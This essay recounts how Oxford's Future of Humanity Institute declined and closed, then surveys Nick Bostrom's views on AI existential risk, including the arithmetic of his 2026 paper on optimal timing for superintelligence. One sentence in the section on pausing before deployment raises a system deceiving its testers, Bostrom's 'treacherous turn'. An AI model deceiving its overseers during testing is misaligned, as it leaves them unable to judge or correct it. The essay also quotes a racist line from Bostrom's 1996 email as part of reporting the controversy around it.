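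In March 2023, an anonymous post titled *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* appeared on a forum for effective altruists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked closely with Bostrom from 2011 to 2015, argued in reply that FHI could not have come into being under anyone else, because academia puts heavy pressure on unusual projects to become ordinary ones. But he had also talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have needlessly annoyed the university, and had spent time on the relationship with the university himself. He suggested that FHI appoint a co-director with real power to do the same.

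This diagnosis seems the most convincing because it explains why Bostrom's style worked for a dozen people but not for forty, and because it comes from someone who had done the missing job.

Bostrom's defence was that the Faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". He said philosophers expect to hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace that person forty years later, whereas FHI needed to hire quickly and change direction. This explains much of the friction with Oxford, but not the complaints of poor communication inside FHI.

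### The freeze

Staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. In 2019 FHI's researchers brainstormed threats to the institute's existence, and several named administrative trouble, including a possible hiring freeze.

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Ough dates it to late that year and says that it was occasionally eased through negotiation. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that such measures were meant to stifle FHI's work.

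The staff had real grievances. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it worldwide. Accepting the money would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

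The university had grievances too, though most were petty. It criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly bills. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The institute then bypassed the Faculty by having Open Philanthropy ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which staff said was badly received.

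Because FHI's staff were on short contracts, a hiring freeze shrank the institute without any dismissals. By June 2022, when Singh left, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Singh had sometimes worked 22-hour days, and the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, aged 23, to the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. In it he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence. The Daily Beast reported that Bostrom released the email because he had heard that someone was searching the group's archives. That person was Émile P. Torres, a former supporter and now a critic of longtermism, the view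 that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

In the accompanying apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting" email and had apologised for it within a day of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise.

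That last remark caused much of the anger. The acting director of the Cambridge centre had wanted an unequivocal rejection of "race science". Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Jonas Sandbrink, by then FHI's only full-time biosecurity researcher, resigned, citing Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice and basic decency.

Some people who replied to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* defended him. They argued that declining to judge a scientific question is different from endorsing racism, and that it was misleading to accuse him of reusing the slur when he had reproduced the old email in full. A former member of staff criticised him on other grounds, saying that he had obviously not had the apology checked and that this showed poor judgement in the head of a prominent institute.

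The university told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and was investigating. It suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work. When his staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university refused to discuss it with them, saying this was a matter for the director.

In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work. The finding did not settle the older dispute about how he ran FHI.

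### Closure, and the competing explanations

Senior staff had been looking for a solution for some time. They considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could direct only the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these things happened. Many staff valued the Oxford name too much to leave. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

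In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". Sandberg calls it "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Publicly, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided to close the institute and recognised its contribution. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had not influenced the decision, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

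The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it. But the email may have made FHI harder to save, because it left the institute without a functioning director for months and embarrassed potential allies.

The capacity explanation is more plausible than FHI's supporters tend to allow. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and Sandberg himself attributes some of the unspent money to the Faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring. But capacity does not explain everything. Open Philanthropy had awarded $400,000 specifically for administration, so money was probably not the main obstacle, and FHI added to the Faculty's workload by fighting over rules that had little to do with its research.

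A commenter on the March 2023 post, who claimed inside information, said that FHI's research agenda had very little to do with its dispute with Oxford. Others debated whether the Global Priorities Institute, a newer and more conventionally academic Oxford institute, proved that work on such unusual topics could coexist with the university. FHI's own history is better evidence that it could, because FHI had studied human extinction and brain emulation in the Faculty of Philosophy for more than a decade before the freeze. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

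The Faculty's motives are harder to establish, because nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. But the Faculty made the decisions that ended the institute, and FHI had given it little reason over the years to decide otherwise. Toby Ord called the closure "overdetermined" in a eulogy at an Oxford pub.

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the field. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. By 2025 Ord was at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit independent of the university. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book when FHI closed. He told Ough that its end was a relief and that he had had his "fill of academia".

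## Bostrom's stated positions on existential risk from AI

Since leaving Oxford, Bostrom has directed research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded (*Media resources and contact information*, his press page). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people alive today could have good reason to accept even a high risk of dying from superintelligence. Some readers of his 2014 book thought he had changed his mind, but whether he had depends on which of his views they meant. He has addressed, at different times, the separate questions of how much is at stake, how likely a catastrophe is, how soon superintelligence may come and how fast to proceed.

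### How much is at stake

Bostrom made his best-known case about the stakes in "Astronomical Waste", a short paper of 2003. It has five steps:

1. With mature technology, our descendants could settle many other star systems and support an enormous number of good lives there.
2. A good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and a future with more such lives is better.
3. Delay therefore has a cost, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy.
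4. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.
5. An existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of that future.

On these premises, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This figure follows if the usable future lasts a billion years, since a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and a one-point cut in the risk of losing everything saves about 1% of it on average. Bostrom concluded that for risk-neutral utilitarians, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", a line quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

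In 2013 Bostrom made a similar case without assuming space travel. If Earth supported a population of one billion for another billion years, those people would live 10^18 years in total, or just over 10^16 lives at current lifespans. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 100 million lives.

Many people reject the second step. It relies on an impersonal view, which counts the good of people who may exist in the future as well as those alive now. On a person-affecting view, which here counts only the good of people alive today, someone who never comes into existence misses nothing. That explains why helping people seems more urgent than creating more of them. But taken strictly, this view also gives no weight to the victims of a policy that would make the Earth uninhabitable in 200 years.

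Thorstad, the critic of fast takeoffs, has raised an objection that applies even if future people count fully. The huge totals depend on humanity surviving for a very long time after the present danger has passed. If every century instead carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would complete four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, but no later risk, would raise that average to five. The added century would be worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount.

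Bostrom's case for astronomical stakes requires existential risk to fall and then stay low. In a 2003 paper on AI ethics, he suggested that a superintelligence could bring this about by helping to remove the other existential risks. If that is the main hope for lasting safety, his case partly depends on superintelligence going well.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously but denied that this makes existential risk uniquely important, since many other actions might also affect the far future. By Bostrom's arithmetic, making the whole future 1% better would be worth about as much as cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point.

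### How likely a catastrophe is

In the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, Bostrom estimated the probability of an existential disaster of any kind, with no time limit. He wrote that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion.

At FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimates from people surveyed were a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction caused by superintelligent AI. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue, though the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower.

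Bostrom's main works give no probability of existential catastrophe from AI alone. *Superintelligence* describes catastrophe as plausibly the default outcome if its premises hold. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, recalls that Bostrom told Business Insider in 2019 that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, but this comparison gives no probability for either.

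None of the probabilities in the 2026 paper is a forecast. Bostrom runs the calculations for seven levels of initial risk between 1% and 99%. In one model, the decision-maker initially treats all seven as equally likely, which gives an average risk of exactly 50%, but this figure is a modelling device and not Bostrom's own estimate.

### How soon superintelligence may come

Bostrom's statements about when superhuman AI might arrive have moved in both directions. In a 1998 paper, he made the case for expecting it within the first third of the twenty-first century. By 2003 he was more guarded, writing only that there was no good reason to consider it negligibly likely to arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quick, perhaps taking days.

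*Superintelligence* was more cautious again. Bostrom thought that the experts in his survey with Müller had left too little room for late arrival dates.

Bostrom's outlook had changed by September 2025, as had that of most people who follow AI. Al-Sibai reports that he told The London Standard, "It's all happening now." He said he was impressed by the speed of recent progress and that the world seemed to be on track towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. In his 2026 paper, he considers cases in which AGI becomes available immediately or after five, ten or twenty years.

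### Who should develop it, and under what controls

In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom expected that sharing code and science would do mostly good in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He thought it could be dangerous close to superintelligence. A developer with a year's lead can spend some of that year on safety, but it loses the lead if its rivals have the same code. However, openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, and sharing safety methods has much less of a downside.

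The paper also noted that openness would probably speed up AI development, which looks good if people alive today have priority but uncertain on the impersonal view. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn took a more general approach, examining how superintelligence differs from other policy problems and which considerations therefore deserve extra weight.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) deals with technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made them in a kitchen from common materials.

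The hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a black ball, and that civilisation will then very probably be devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause destruction. Leaving this condition could require extremely effective policing, perhaps with surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global government. Bostrom described these measures as what safety might require but did not recommend them. They could also produce the permanent dictatorship that he had classed as an existential disaster in 2002.

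His 2025 proposal, open global investment, is much less drastic. Private companies would develop AGI under stronger government rules, and investors worldwide, including governments, could buy shares in them. Bostrom compared this with a secret national project and an international laboratory. It would need fewer new institutions than either, and foreign shareholders would have a financial reason not to sabotage the leading company. But people with no savings cannot buy shares, so the plan would spread ownership much more evenly across countries than between rich and poor.

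### The 2026 paper's arithmetic

In his earliest advice on the pace of AI development, in 2003, Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would probably minimize the total danger. He reasoned that superintelligence could help with advanced nanotechnology if it came first, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. This is compatible with "Astronomical Waste" because he favored speed as a way to lower the total risk.

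*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view and argues from ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation considered by a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

The simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

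(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Almost all of this comes from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if those years were also twice as good.

Few people think the choice is now or never, so the next model allows waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Waiting has a price because people go on dying. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

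P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk is already below P, the model says to launch at once.

The table applies this formula to an initial risk of 50%. For comparison, the last two columns show results for the same problem on a simple impersonal view, assuming that other existential risks are 0.1% a year, that a successful launch ends them, and that new generations fully replace people who die. Under these assumptions, the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

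| Risk removed by each year's safety work | Best delay for people alive today | Risk at launch | Best delay, impersonal view | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

For people alive today, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk little when progress is slow, and the work is soon done when it is fast. The impersonal view favours a longer wait in every row, and the difference is largest where safety progress is slow. In the first row, the interests of people alive today favour launching now, despite a roughly 50% chance of human extinction, while the impersonal view favours waiting until the 2190s.

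Even the impersonal view doesn't justify waiting millions of years. If there were no other existential risks and the usable future lasted a billion years, the best delay in the 10% row would be about 170 years. The 10 million years in "Astronomical Waste" is the delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk could justify, and steady safety work would achieve that reduction much sooner.

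### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Modest delays are still best in most of the paper's later, more realistic models. Giving less weight to distant years generally lengthens the best delay, because much of the gain from superintelligence lies centuries away. Assuming a better quality of life after superintelligence arrives shortens it. Most people would refuse a coin-flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and including that reluctance in the model makes its results more cautious.

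Bostrom distinguishes the time before AGI exists from the time between having it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. On this view, a month's pause between building AGI and deploying it widely would improve safety far more than a month's delay before AGI exists.

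Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means moving quickly towards AGI, then being prepared to slow down before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, he recommends a pause of months or a few years at that point. In some, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner. This strategy depends on developers being able to stop once they have a valuable system. It also assumes that a system still under test is fairly safe to have around, which is doubtful if the system can deceive its testers, as Bostrom's own idea of the "treacherous turn" implies.

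Bostrom's view of a pause in AI development depends on who imposes it. He most favours a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is currently only months long. A government moratorium could last longer, and an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. A global ban might become permanent, or need an enforcement system with totalitarian tendencies. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if they were level in AI development, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

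Bostrom also warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would leap ahead dangerously once the pause ended. These risks are plausible, but the paper does not estimate how likely any of them is, and it devotes only a few lines to the possible good side effects of campaigning for a pause. It also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

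### What the critics said, and whether he changed his mind

Critics objected that the result depends mainly on the person-affecting premise. If only the lives of people now alive matter, and only AI can greatly extend those lives, then a large gamble on AI follows almost automatically, no matter how the models are refined. The table above supports this objection.

Several critics added that Bostrom's model is too narrow even for people alive today, because it measures years of healthy life and leaves out their desire for their children to have good lives and for the world to continue after them. Bostrom does discuss love for children and grandchildren, but thinks younger people's concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. That may be right for family ties, but it doesn't account for the wish that humanity should go on.

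Others pointed out that some failures might be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Critics also wanted an estimate of how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress could justify much longer delays. For example, if medicine cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years after that would do less harm than waiting ten years does now. But he never says how likely such a breakthrough is.

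Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. His earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. This is a good defence of the paper's method but a weaker one of its rhetoric, because the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying that this holds only on one ethical view.

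Bostrom's writing since 2003 gives little evidence that he reversed his position. The section on person-affecting ethics in "Astronomical Waste" already explained that someone who cares about existing people, and thinks those people might live to benefit from advanced technology, has reason to want speed as well as safety. *Superintelligence* has a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", and when it ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, it adds "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". The worry about a permanent ban is also old, since the 2002 paper counted a lasting halt to technological progress as an existential disaster.

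But Bostrom's emphasis has changed a great deal. An argument that took up a few pages of *Superintelligence* is now the subject of a whole paper, published at a time when he thinks AGI may be close and a pause is a live political question. He has left the impersonal analysis, which he once treated as the main one, for future work. He has not said how much weight each view should get, so readers cannot work out from his models how long he thinks the world should wait.
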